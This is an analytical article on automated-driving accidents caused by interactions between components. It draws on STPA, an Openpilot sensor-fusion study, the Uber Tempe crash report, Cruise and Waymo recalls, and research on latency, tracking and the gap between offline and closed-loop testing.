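These examples prove that accidents can happen without any component failing. Leveson chose them to make that point, so they don't show what share of accidents happen this way.

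### How STPA looks for unsafe actions

Leveson's hazard analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), does not start from a list of parts that might break. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, with the commands that each controller issues and the feedback it receives. For every command, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, and the analyst reverses each unsafe action to get a constraint. For a car's brakes, the results might include these:

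| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The car does not brake when a cyclist cuts in close ahead | It must brake when a cyclist cuts in close ahead |
| Giving the command | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | It must not brake hard on a clear road |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts braking a second after the cyclist enters its lane | It must start braking within half a second |
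| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The car releases the brakes when a bus briefly hides the cyclist | It must keep braking until the cyclist is out of its path |

The analyst waits until then to ask why the unsafe action might occur. A part may have broken, or the controller's model of the situation may be wrong even though the information it receives is correct. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is active, the wheels may momentarily stop turning, and the sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero. The brake computer then registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

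The method has revealed similar scenarios in systems that are not yet running. A 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki, as summarised by MIT, examines plans to automate part of the driving on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed railway. It identifies a scenario in which every component works, yet the train departs without anyone detecting a passenger caught between it and the platform doors.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe action as provably complete. That holds for the categories, but an analyst still has to think of the circumstances, such as a bus hiding a cyclist. Leveson and Thomas also report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more, although they developed the method and are not neutral judges. STPA produces scenarios that could happen, so someone has to examine a particular crash to establish that it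 was an interaction failure.

### A counterfactual test in Openpilot

*Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this for many simulated crashes of Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that controls the car while a human driver supervises. Openpilot's speed control relies on a fusion rule that combines camera and radar estimates of the vehicle ahead.

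If the car is moving very slowly and something is close ahead, the default rule returns the nearest radar reading. Otherwise, if the camera network gives no vehicle a confidence above 50 percent, the rule outputs "no vehicle", regardless of the radar readings. If the network is confident enough, the rule returns the radar reading that best matches the camera's estimate, or the estimate itself if no reading matches.

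Zhong and colleagues define a "fusion fault" as a moment when the fused output is clearly worse than the best sensor. At time *t*, let *S*<sub>tj</sub> be the reading from sensor *j*, *F*<sub>t</sub> the fused output and *GT*<sub>t</sub> the true value. A fusion fault occurs if

$$\min_{j}\,\mathrm{dist}(S_{tj}, GT_t) + th_{err} < \mathrm{dist}(F_t, GT_t)$$

where *th*<sub>err</sub> is a tolerance for small differences. A "fusion error" occurs if the whole system fails because of the fusion method. They count only collisions in the car's own lane as failures, because Openpilot's steering does not use the fused data. Despite its name, a fusion error is therefore a safety violation and not a component error.

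In one of the crashes that Zhong and colleagues describe, a cyclist cuts in from the right. At the critical moment, the cyclist is 2.9 metres ahead. The radar reads 3.9 metres, while the camera network estimates 11.8 metres with a confidence of 13.5 percent. Because that confidence is below 50 percent, the fusion rule outputs "no vehicle", and the car accelerates into the cyclist. The inequality requires a number for the fused output, and "no vehicle" isn't one, but any sensible convention for assigning a number makes this output a fault. Even outputting the camera's estimate would have been a fault, because its error of 8.9 metres exceeds the radar's error of 1.0 metre plus the 4 metres that Zhong and colleagues tolerate in distances.

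Zhong and colleagues looked for such crashes with an evolutionary search, which runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the most promising, and recombines and alters them to make the next batch. The most promising scenarios were those that brought the car close to a collision and produced many fusion faults in the last 2.5 seconds. Each scenario had 76 adjustable settings, covering the weather, the light, and the types, speeds and lane changes of six other vehicles. Each search ran 500 simulations. They tested two fusion rules, Openpilot's default and one from the software company MathWorks, on a local road and on a motorway. Across the four combinations, the search found 23 to 65 percent more fusion errors than the better of two simpler searches.

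A crash that follows a fusion fault may have another cause, so they reran every crash with a different fusion method. Messages between the simulator and Openpilot took longer when the computer was busy, and this delay alone could change whether the car crashed. To prevent this, they made the two programs advance in fixed steps, each waiting for the other. As a check, they repeated 100 runs with a collision and 100 without, and all 200 had the same outcome as before.

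The replacement was "best-sensor fusion", which always outputs the sensor reading closest to the truth. They counted a crash as a fusion error if it disappeared after the replacement, and discarded it otherwise. They found more than 150 fusion errors this way. Openpilot's collision warning was on throughout and did not sound in any of them.

Best-sensor fusion chooses the reading closest to the true distance, which a real fusion method doesn't know. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no real method could do this, but argue that the check produces no false positives because, if best-sensor fusion avoids the crash, the original fusion method must have caused it. This claim is too strong, because the rerun shows that choosing the better reading would have prevented the crash, but not that any rule could have identified that reading from the sensor readings alone.

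Their attempted repair partly closes this gap. They altered the MathWorks rule to also consider vehicles drifting towards the car's lane, which requires no knowledge of the ground truth. When they switched to the altered rule shortly before each crash, the car avoided 137 of 182 distinct fusion errors. It avoided 110 of the 130 from Openpilot's default rule, but only 27 of the 52 from the original MathWorks rule. So a realistic rule could have prevented at least three quarters of these crashes. However, they tested it only on crashes they had already found, and it might cause others.

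These results all come from simulations that used an old version of Openpilot (0.8.5) and a simulated radar built by Zhong and colleagues. The study shows how such crashes can arise, but its counts don't measure how often they happen in real cars.

### The fusion rule is a component too

One can object that none of these crashes is an interaction failure, because the fusion rule is itself a faulty component. It has its own input and output, and Zhong and colleagues showed that replacing it prevents the crash.

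Whether the fusion rule failed depends on its specification. If the specification says to ignore anything that the camera network rates at 50 percent or less, the rule met it. In another of the crashes, a car blocked the road and the camera network's confidence was 49.9 percent, so the rule discarded an accurate radar reading. If the specification instead says that the fused output must never be much worse than the best sensor, the rule violated it. But that requirement is the inequality above, and a rule without access to the ground truth cannot always satisfy it.

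The reruns don't show which component was at fault, because Zhong and colleagues replaced only the fusion method. If they had instead corrected the camera network in the cyclist case, it would have reported a vehicle about 2.9 metres ahead with high confidence. The rule would then probably have matched this to the radar reading of 3.9 metres, and the car would have braked. As with the van, correcting either of two components may remove the violation. The same ambiguity affects tools that search for causes automatically.

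The 50 percent threshold is also reasonable in itself. Radar picks up vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and Zhong and colleagues point out that a car which followed the closest radar reading might never pass a slow vehicle in the next lane. Requiring the camera network to confirm a vehicle avoids this, and works well as long as it is rarely unsure about something directly ahead. The same rule could be safe with one camera network and dangerous with another, a kind of dependence engineers call entanglement.

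Another crash is a better example of an interaction failure than the cyclist case. The camera network overestimated the distance to the car ahead. One radar reading for that car was close to correct, but the reading for a pickup truck in the next lane matched the camera's estimate better, so the rule used the truck's. The car slowed down too gradually to avoid a crash. The camera's error mattered because of where the truck was and how the rule matches readings, so calling this a failure of the rule alone leaves out most of the explanation.

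The objection holds for some of the crashes, at least from an engineer's point of view. If a realistic change to one component prevents a crash and causes no new ones, it is reasonable to treat that component as badly designed. The 137 avoided crashes may be such cases, but to be sure, someone would have to test the altered rule on scenarios that the original handled well.

### Missing requirements

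A more general objection is that every interaction failure is really a component failure with a missing requirement. The Mars Polar Lander's software should have ignored the leg sensors until the legs had finished unfolding. Leveson and Thomas themselves say that the software requirements did not mention the false signals. If the requirements had included this rule, the same behaviour would have been an ordinary software failure. Likewise, the planner that passed too close to the cyclist lacked a requirement to allow for the width of the handlebar.

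Engineers can nearly always write such a requirement after an accident, but they would have had to know it beforehand, and often they can only work it out from the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

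They leave the network out and model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, as a finite set of states with steps between them. First they check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if every position estimate is perfect. A violation at this stage comes from the controller and the aircraft's motion, however good the network is. (Fan and colleagues assumed that their driving controller would pass the equivalent check.) Next, they mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and work backwards to the estimates that could lead there. Ruling those out leaves the "weakest assumption", which permits every sequence of estimates that is sure to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, and no others. Within the model, the system is safe if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

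This assumption is a requirement on the network, and developers can use it to train and test the network separately. But the calculation uses the controller, the aircraft and the safety requirement, not the network's internals, so changing the controller may change the requirement on the network. The "perception contract" in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* is similar. It lists the outputs that a perception component is allowed to produce for each true state of the system. The list must cover what the component actually outputs in the relevant conditions, and any output on the list must keep the whole system within its safe states. Developers can't check the second of these by examining the component alone.

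The requirement on the whole system may not even determine a single requirement for each component. The car behind the van planned a gap 1 metre larger than the smallest allowed. The detector's and the controller's errors together must not exceed that metre, but the team could allow each of them half a metre, or allow the detector 80 centimetres and the controller 20. Until the team chooses a division, there is no fact about which component was too inaccurate.

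So the objection is right that the label depends on what the specifications contain at the time. Once a team has added the missing requirement, a repeat of the same violation counts as a component failure, and an offline test can catch it. Teams often haven't added the requirement. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research offering guarantees about systems with physical parts, found that safety guarantees come with explicit assumptions about perception less often than one would expect, given how much unsafe behaviour starts with a missed obstacle or an outdated detection. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were even rarer.

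## How one component's output misleads the next

Every interface depends on assumptions that the data format doesn't record. A motion predictor that receives a list of objects relies on the list being current, the labels being right, and a "new" object having only just appeared. If one of these assumptions is false, the predictor can work as its developers intended and still give the planner a dangerous forecast.

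Companies rarely publish these assumptions, so much of the public evidence comes from official records of crashes and recalls. The records vary in quality. Federal investigators with access to the car's data wrote the report on Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe. Manufacturers write the recall reports themselves, usually in a few pages, and three of the four discussed below give nothing under "description of the cause".

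### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 20 metres per second (45 mph) while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

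Uber's software forecast an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The class determined the object's goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could forecast a crossing from her measured velocity if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

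Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's history. That left the forecast with a single position and no velocity. The car's log shows the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
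| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her is no longer possible; braking suppressed for one second |
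| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |

Radar detected the woman more than 100 metres away, which left ample time to stop. But until the last second and a half, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. After each change of class, it treated her as standing still. When a class lasted for two readings, the software used the goal associated with that class and predicted that she would move up the road alongside the car. She was actually walking across the road, and at 1.5 metres per second, a person covers more than 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, or about two lanes of that road.

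The plan to steer round her had the same flaw. It would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, towards the side where the car was going to pass, so the plan was useless three tenths of a second later.

By then, avoiding her required what Uber defined as an emergency manoeuvre, one that needed a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After this delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

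Removing the one-second rule alone would have changed little. The car was travelling at 19.3 m/s 1.2 seconds before impact, roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so it would still have hit her at about 15.5 m/s. If full braking of 7 m/s² had been available at once, the impact speed would have been about 8 m/s. These rough calculations ignore any delay in the brakes.

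Keeping the tracking history is the software change most likely to have prevented the crash. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed the woman for over a second, and her positions would have shown steady sideways movement. The change would probably have worked, but the forecast would still have needed to give that movement more weight than the goal of a "vehicle" in a traffic lane. Uber made the change after the crash. In its simulation of the same scene, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But that version also recognised her as a pedestrian and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

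Another change, leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, has more direct evidence behind it. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, which was usually enough because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

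### The NTSB's probable cause

Throughout the trip, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure. The NTSB's statement of probable cause centres on the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television programme for the entire drive. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

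The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency," the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely looked at video from the driver-facing cameras. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's impaired crossing away from a crosswalk (she had methamphetamine in her blood).

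Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. Yet the software did not include crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals.

The probable cause and the account of the software are consistent if the operator counts as part of the system. The one-second rule was tolerable only if someone was watching the road, and no part of the system checked whether anyone was. The assumption that the operator was watching failed in the same way as the assumptions at the interfaces between programs.

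### Lost history and discarded uncertainty

A system can lose an object's history even when the object's label doesn't change. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car was following another vehicle on a highway when that vehicle temporarily disappeared from the perception output. When the gap lasted more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated the returning vehicle as newly detected. Emergency braking then started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

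At 30 m/s, a car travels 18 metres during a delay of 0.6 seconds. The delay is also longer than the shortest gaps that caused it. A vehicle that has been missing for half a second is in nearly the same place as before, and a tracker that carried its old velocity across the gap would let the controller continue almost as before. The study examines deliberate attacks on lidar, so its collision rate doesn't show how often this occurs in normal driving. But the controller receives the same empty list whether an attacker or a bad detection removed the vehicle.

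One component's uncertainty can also fail to reach the next. In Tempe, the repeated switching between "vehicle" and "other" was evidence that the classifier could not identify the object. The forecast used only the current class, so the switching affected it only by erasing the object's history.

Suppose a classifier assigns an object a 40 percent chance of being a vehicle, 35 percent of being something unknown and 25 percent of being a pedestrian. If it passes on only the most probable label, the predictor receives "vehicle" and forecasts a path along the lane. If pedestrians in that position cross the road 80 percent of the time, the chance that the object crosses is at least 20 percent. A planner that slows down whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 10 percent would have slowed if it had received all three numbers.

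Openpilot's fusion rule similarly discards uncertainty when it turns a camera confidence of 49.9 percent into "no vehicle". Passing on the full probabilities helps only if they are roughly correct, and it will make the car brake more often for things that turn out to be harmless. Uber tried to handle false alarms with its one-second rule at the end of the chain, after the software had discarded most of the information that could have separated them from real ones.

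### A hidden bus and a towed truck

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car first perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section, and the bus began to slow down. The software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and expected the rear section to follow it, so the car braked too late.

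The forecast gave more weight to an outdated estimate of the front section's motion than to the visible slowing of the rear. Both assumptions behind the forecast were sensible, since a system should keep estimating where hidden objects are, and the back of a bus does follow the front. But if a bus travelling at 8 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², after three seconds it is 9 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. An error of that size is more than enough to cause a collision at a normal city following distance.

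The most promising single change would have been to let the observed motion of the rear section override the assumed motion of the front. Marking the front section's speed as an old estimate would have served the same purpose if the predictor used the mark. Cruise updated the software two days after the crash and recalled 300 units, but its report does not describe the new rule.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a different problem, with a towed vehicle. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a central turn lane, at an angle that left the pickup sticking out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

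Waymo attributes the collisions to an incorrect forecast of the pickup's motion. Most vehicles travel in the direction they point, and most towed vehicles follow directly behind whatever is pulling them. Throughout the tow, the pickup did neither because its rearmost wheels were turned to one side. Waymo's report does not specify which of these default assumptions the software relied on.

The first default can mislead a planner. Suppose a pickup is moving straight along the road at 10 m/s with its body at 20 degrees to the road. A forecast that follows the body's direction puts the pickup nearly 7 metres to one side after two seconds, well clear of the lane. Nothing in that forecast would make the planner slow down, although the pickup will still be in the way.

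The natural fix is to rely on the measured velocity once it has disagreed with the orientation for, say, a second. A tracker needs only a few sweeps to detect the disagreement. The second collision also shows a weakness of running identical software across a fleet. Both cars' software relied on the same assumption, so their forecasting errors were not independent. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

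### A side impact that wasn't

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the component responsible for the second movement, the collision detection subsystem. After a collision, this subsystem chooses whether the car should stay where it is or pull over out of traffic, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seems. Here it misclassified a frontal collision as a lateral one, and the rule, working as intended on the wrong label, made the car pull over. Pulling over is a reasonable response after another vehicle has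 scraped the side of the car.

Cruise (2024) published a more detailed analysis in which the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the label back to the tracker. The tracked position that the subsystem received did not match the woman's real position, so the subsystem could not determine where the car had hit her. Exponent concluded that this contributed to the subsystem labelling the crash a side collision.

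The map also contained an error. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software rejected the location and drove on to find a better one. The car would probably have stayed still if the map had been correct, even with the wrong label. With the right label, it would have made an emergency stop regardless of the map.

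Exponent found that the tracker's trouble classifying the woman did not contribute to the pull-over, although it resembles the problem in Tempe. Cruise's collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian, so the intermittent label made no difference. The pull-over resulted in part from the inaccurate estimate of her position.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines in the published reports and finds further losses of information. The car tracked the woman for more than half a minute, then dropped her track two seconds before hitting her. After that it classified her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before impact, in response to "occupied space" ahead rather than a tracked person. Koopman argues that the car had recent evidence that someone had probably been hit, and that it should not have moved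 again without a remote operator's approval.

Koopman also points to an earlier missed warning. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's forecasts of their paths were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software received these forecasts and checked whether either path conflicted with the car's own, but it had no rule for checking whether the two paths conflicted with each other.

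It is less clear whether an earlier response would have prevented the first impact. Exponent calculated that braking when the woman landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have avoided the impact, but judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have managed this. Koopman replies that a computer driver with allegedly superhuman reactions should be held to a higher standard. The dragging is a clearer case, because even Exponent accepts that an attentive human would have stopped to investigate.

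The car stopped the second time because the woman's body was holding back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds put the system into a degraded mode. The system never recognised that a person was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 units and reported that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, only the largest fleets could expect to see the failure in road tests.

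### Water that the car detected

In the incident behind Waymo's May 2026 flood recall, the car detected the hazard correctly, unlike in the Cruise and Uber cases. On 20 April, the empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the report filed with NHTSA, it detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

The detection was uncertain, since the water was only "potentially" untraversable, and slowing down is a common way to handle uncertainty. It works for hazards that become harmless at low speed, such as a pothole. But even a slow car can lose control in water that is too deep to cross, so slowing down was a poor response to being unsure whether to drive on or stop.

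The report doesn't explain why the car kept going. One plausible reason is that the planner weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping in front of fast traffic. The most direct way to prevent the violation would have been to require the car to stop, or turn off the road if it could, before any water it had not established to be shallow. Such a rule would cause unnecessary stops, perhaps many in heavy rain.

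Waymo's first remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix. In November 2026, as Rivers notes, the company dealt with closed freeway lanes in the same way, by taking its cars off freeways altogether. Avoiding dangerous conditions doesn't require anyone to know which component was at fault, but it works only if the company can predict where those conditions will occur.

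### When components disagree about the time

A measured position is correct only for the moment of measurement, so combining two accurate measurements from different moments can put objects in the wrong place. If a car driving at 20 m/s combines a lidar sweep with an estimate of its own position from a tenth of a second later, it places everything in the sweep 2 metres too far along the road. If the car is also turning at 17 degrees per second, an object 30 metres away shifts sideways by about 0.9 metres.

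A constant delay is fairly harmless if its length is known, because the receiver can then move each object forward by the right amount. A delay that varies is harder to correct. Suppose the car approaches a parked van at 20 m/s and one timestamp is wrong by a hundredth of a second. The van's position is then wrong by only 20 centimetres, but a tracker that compares positions a tenth of a second apart will calculate that the van is moving at 2 m/s, unless it smooths out the error over several sweeps.

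Sanghi (2026), an engineer who has worked on automated vehicles at several companies, writes in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles* that perception, localisation, prediction and control can each be correct on their own and still "disagree about when the world state is true". The car then brakes late, but the software reports no fault. A delay in one stage also tends to spread, because later components either wait for its output or use an old one.

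Sanghi lists three related problems. Vibration and temperature changes can shift a sensor slightly, so its outputs remain plausible but no longer line up with those of the other sensors. Programs that run fast enough on average can slow each other down when traffic is dense and they compete for the same processors. The driving software can also issue a plan while the vehicle's own electronics are recovering from a fault and not accepting commands. All three problems are easy to miss before road tests because recorded data preserves only one order of events and simulators usually have cleaner timing than a real car. The article is a practitioner's account without measurements, so it is better evidence that such failures exist than of how common they are.

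*COLA* (2023) measures how reducing tail latency affects safety in two modular driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's open-source Apollo. Tail latency is the delay in the slowest cycles, which can be far longer than the average. The study redesigned both systems to reduce it and ran the original and modified versions in 8,000 simulated 25-second scenarios of normal traffic. The modified Apollo failed to keep the safe distances required by Mobileye's rules 72.7 percent less often than the original, and the modified Autoware 47.3 percent less often.

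These reductions are large for a change meant to speed up reactions rather than improve detection or planning. Each comparison uses the same safe-distance formula before and after the change. The normal-traffic runs are less informative about crashes because the study reports only that its changes did not add any.

Other experiments add a fixed delay to see how much a driving system can tolerate. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this with single networks that drive a car directly:

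| Added delay | Routes completed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | 92 to 100% | 0 to 25% |
| 200 ms | 0 to 8% | 83 to 100% |

Most of the change occurs at a delay of around 150 milliseconds. The percentages all look like multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about twelve runs per setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain. It will also differ between vehicles, because a slower car covers less ground during the same delay and a controller designed for a known delay can compensate for it. The shape of the curve probably does carry over to other vehicles. With a small delay, the car acts on slightly outdated information, but with a larger one it corrects errors that no longer exist, and those corrections create new errors through feedback.

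*Beyond Planning* (2026) compared two ways of controlling a simulated car between perception updates. One held the last command until the next update arrived. The other used a small, fast part of the network to keep recalculating the command. When perception ran only five times a second, driving performance collapsed with the held command but hardly changed with the fast recalculation. Perception was equally infrequent in both versions, so slow perception alone did not cause the collapse. The cause was the assumption that a command remains suitable until the next one arrives.

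### Which of these are interaction failures

A timing mismatch is the clearest interaction failure in the strict sense. The recorded cases are less tidy:

| Case | Interaction failure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Loose sense, possibly strict | The labels were wrong, but keeping the history would probably have made them harmless |
| Cruise, bus | Neither | One wrong forecast explains the crash, and the slowing rear section was in view |
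| Waymo, towed truck | Neither | One wrong forecast explains both collisions |
| Cruise, dragging | Loose sense | Correcting either the impact label or the map would probably have kept the car still |
| Waymo, flood | Neither | The detection was right, and the decision to continue explains the violation |

The classification of the three recalls as "neither" is provisional, because each report treats the whole driving system as the recalled part and doesn't describe the tracker, predictor and planner separately. In the bus crash, which Cruise attributes to a prediction issue, the tracker may have passed on an old speed without marking it as old. If the tracker's specification allowed this and the predictor's developers had assumed that all speeds were current, the crash would belong in the strict category.

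The flood case could be reclassified for a similar reason. If the detector's developers used "potentially untraversable" to mean "do not enter", and the planner's developers took it to mean "approach with care", then both components met their specifications. There is no public evidence that this happened, and a poor decision rule is the simpler explanation.

Whether the Uber crash was an interaction failure in the loose or the strict sense depends on why the classifier never recognised the woman. A component that fails to identify a person in more than five seconds would violate most reasonable specifications, which makes the crash an interaction failure in the loose sense. But in one passage, the NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the design, which did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. On that reading, the classifier, the forecast and the braking rule all worked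 as Uber had designed them to, and the crash was an interaction failure in the strict sense.

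## Judging whether component errors will lead to violations

Engineers usually have to judge a system before it has had any crashes, when most of their evidence is component test scores, such as the share of cyclists that a detector finds or the average error of a steering network. These scores are averages over thousands of frames, but whether a car commits a safety violation depends on which frames were wrong, in what order, and what the car was doing at the time.

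### Small errors that add up

Suppose a car's front wheels point half a degree too far left on a straight road. At 10 metres per second, with 2.8 metres between the axles, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 320 metres. It is 16 centimetres off course after one second, 62 centimetres after two and 1.4 metres after three.

An offline test would record only a half-degree error in every frame. In closed loop, each new image shows the road from a little further left, and the network has to steer back from a position that may be rare in its training data.

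The average size of the error also ignores its direction. A network that is always half a degree too far left gets the same score as one that alternates between half a degree left and half a degree right, although the alternating errors nearly cancel out.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how much offline and closed-loop tests disagree for their three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They ran each network through 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of settings for road, weather, vehicle and surroundings at least once. A network failed the offline test if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more, and failed the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The thresholds are roughly equivalent, since a car heading 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

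| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 percent of scenarios respectively. Of the 224 closed-loop failures, the offline test missed 150, or two thirds. In one of these, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

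Overall, the networks failed 83 percent of their closed-loop runs. They failed 77 percent of the runs in scenarios they had passed offline, and 97 percent in scenarios they had failed offline. Failing the offline test therefore reliably predicted a closed-loop failure, but passing it barely lowered the chance of one. Because these networks drove so poorly, predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than relying on the offline test. The comparison might be different for networks that usually stay in their lane.

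Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which offline testing of the network alone could replace online testing in a simulated vehicle. They used an algorithm to learn if-then rules from the scenario settings, then ran more scenarios to check each rule. No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71 percent, give or take ten points. Disagreement was sometimes easier to predict. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results differed about 95 percent of the time.

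The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) mentions a later replication with improved methods that found a closer link between the two tests. Each network in the original study steered alone, so the study shows feedback between a network and the road, not interaction between models. A chain of components has the same feedback, and it can also fail because a later component discards stored information after an earlier one produces several bad outputs in a row.

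### Misses that come in a row

Suppose a detector misses a cyclist in 5 percent of frames, and the planner forgets an object after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given three frames are all misses is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125 percent. But misses often have a cause that lasts, such as glare or a parked van that hides half the bicycle. Suppose a miss follows another miss 80 percent of the time. The chance is now

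$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.032$$

or 3.2 percent, which is 256 times higher. The average score is the same 95 percent as before, as long as only about 1 percent of successful detections are followed by a miss.

At ten frames a second, the detector with independent misses would make the planner lose track of a continuously visible cyclist about once every 14 minutes. The detector with clustered misses would do so about once every 16 seconds. This is about 54 times as often, rather than 256 times, because one long run of misses fills several three-frame windows. A detector that missed 10 percent of frames independently would have a three-frame figure of only 0.1 percent, so it would be much safer than the clustered one despite its worse score.

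The limit of three misses is invented, but real trackers have similar settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list five frames for a version of Autoware, six for Baidu's Apollo and 40 for a tracker from the research literature. With the same detector, a longer memory has this effect:

| Misses in a row before the object is forgotten | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
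|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0125% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 0.0000016% | 1.6% |
| 40 | Practically zero | 0.0008% |

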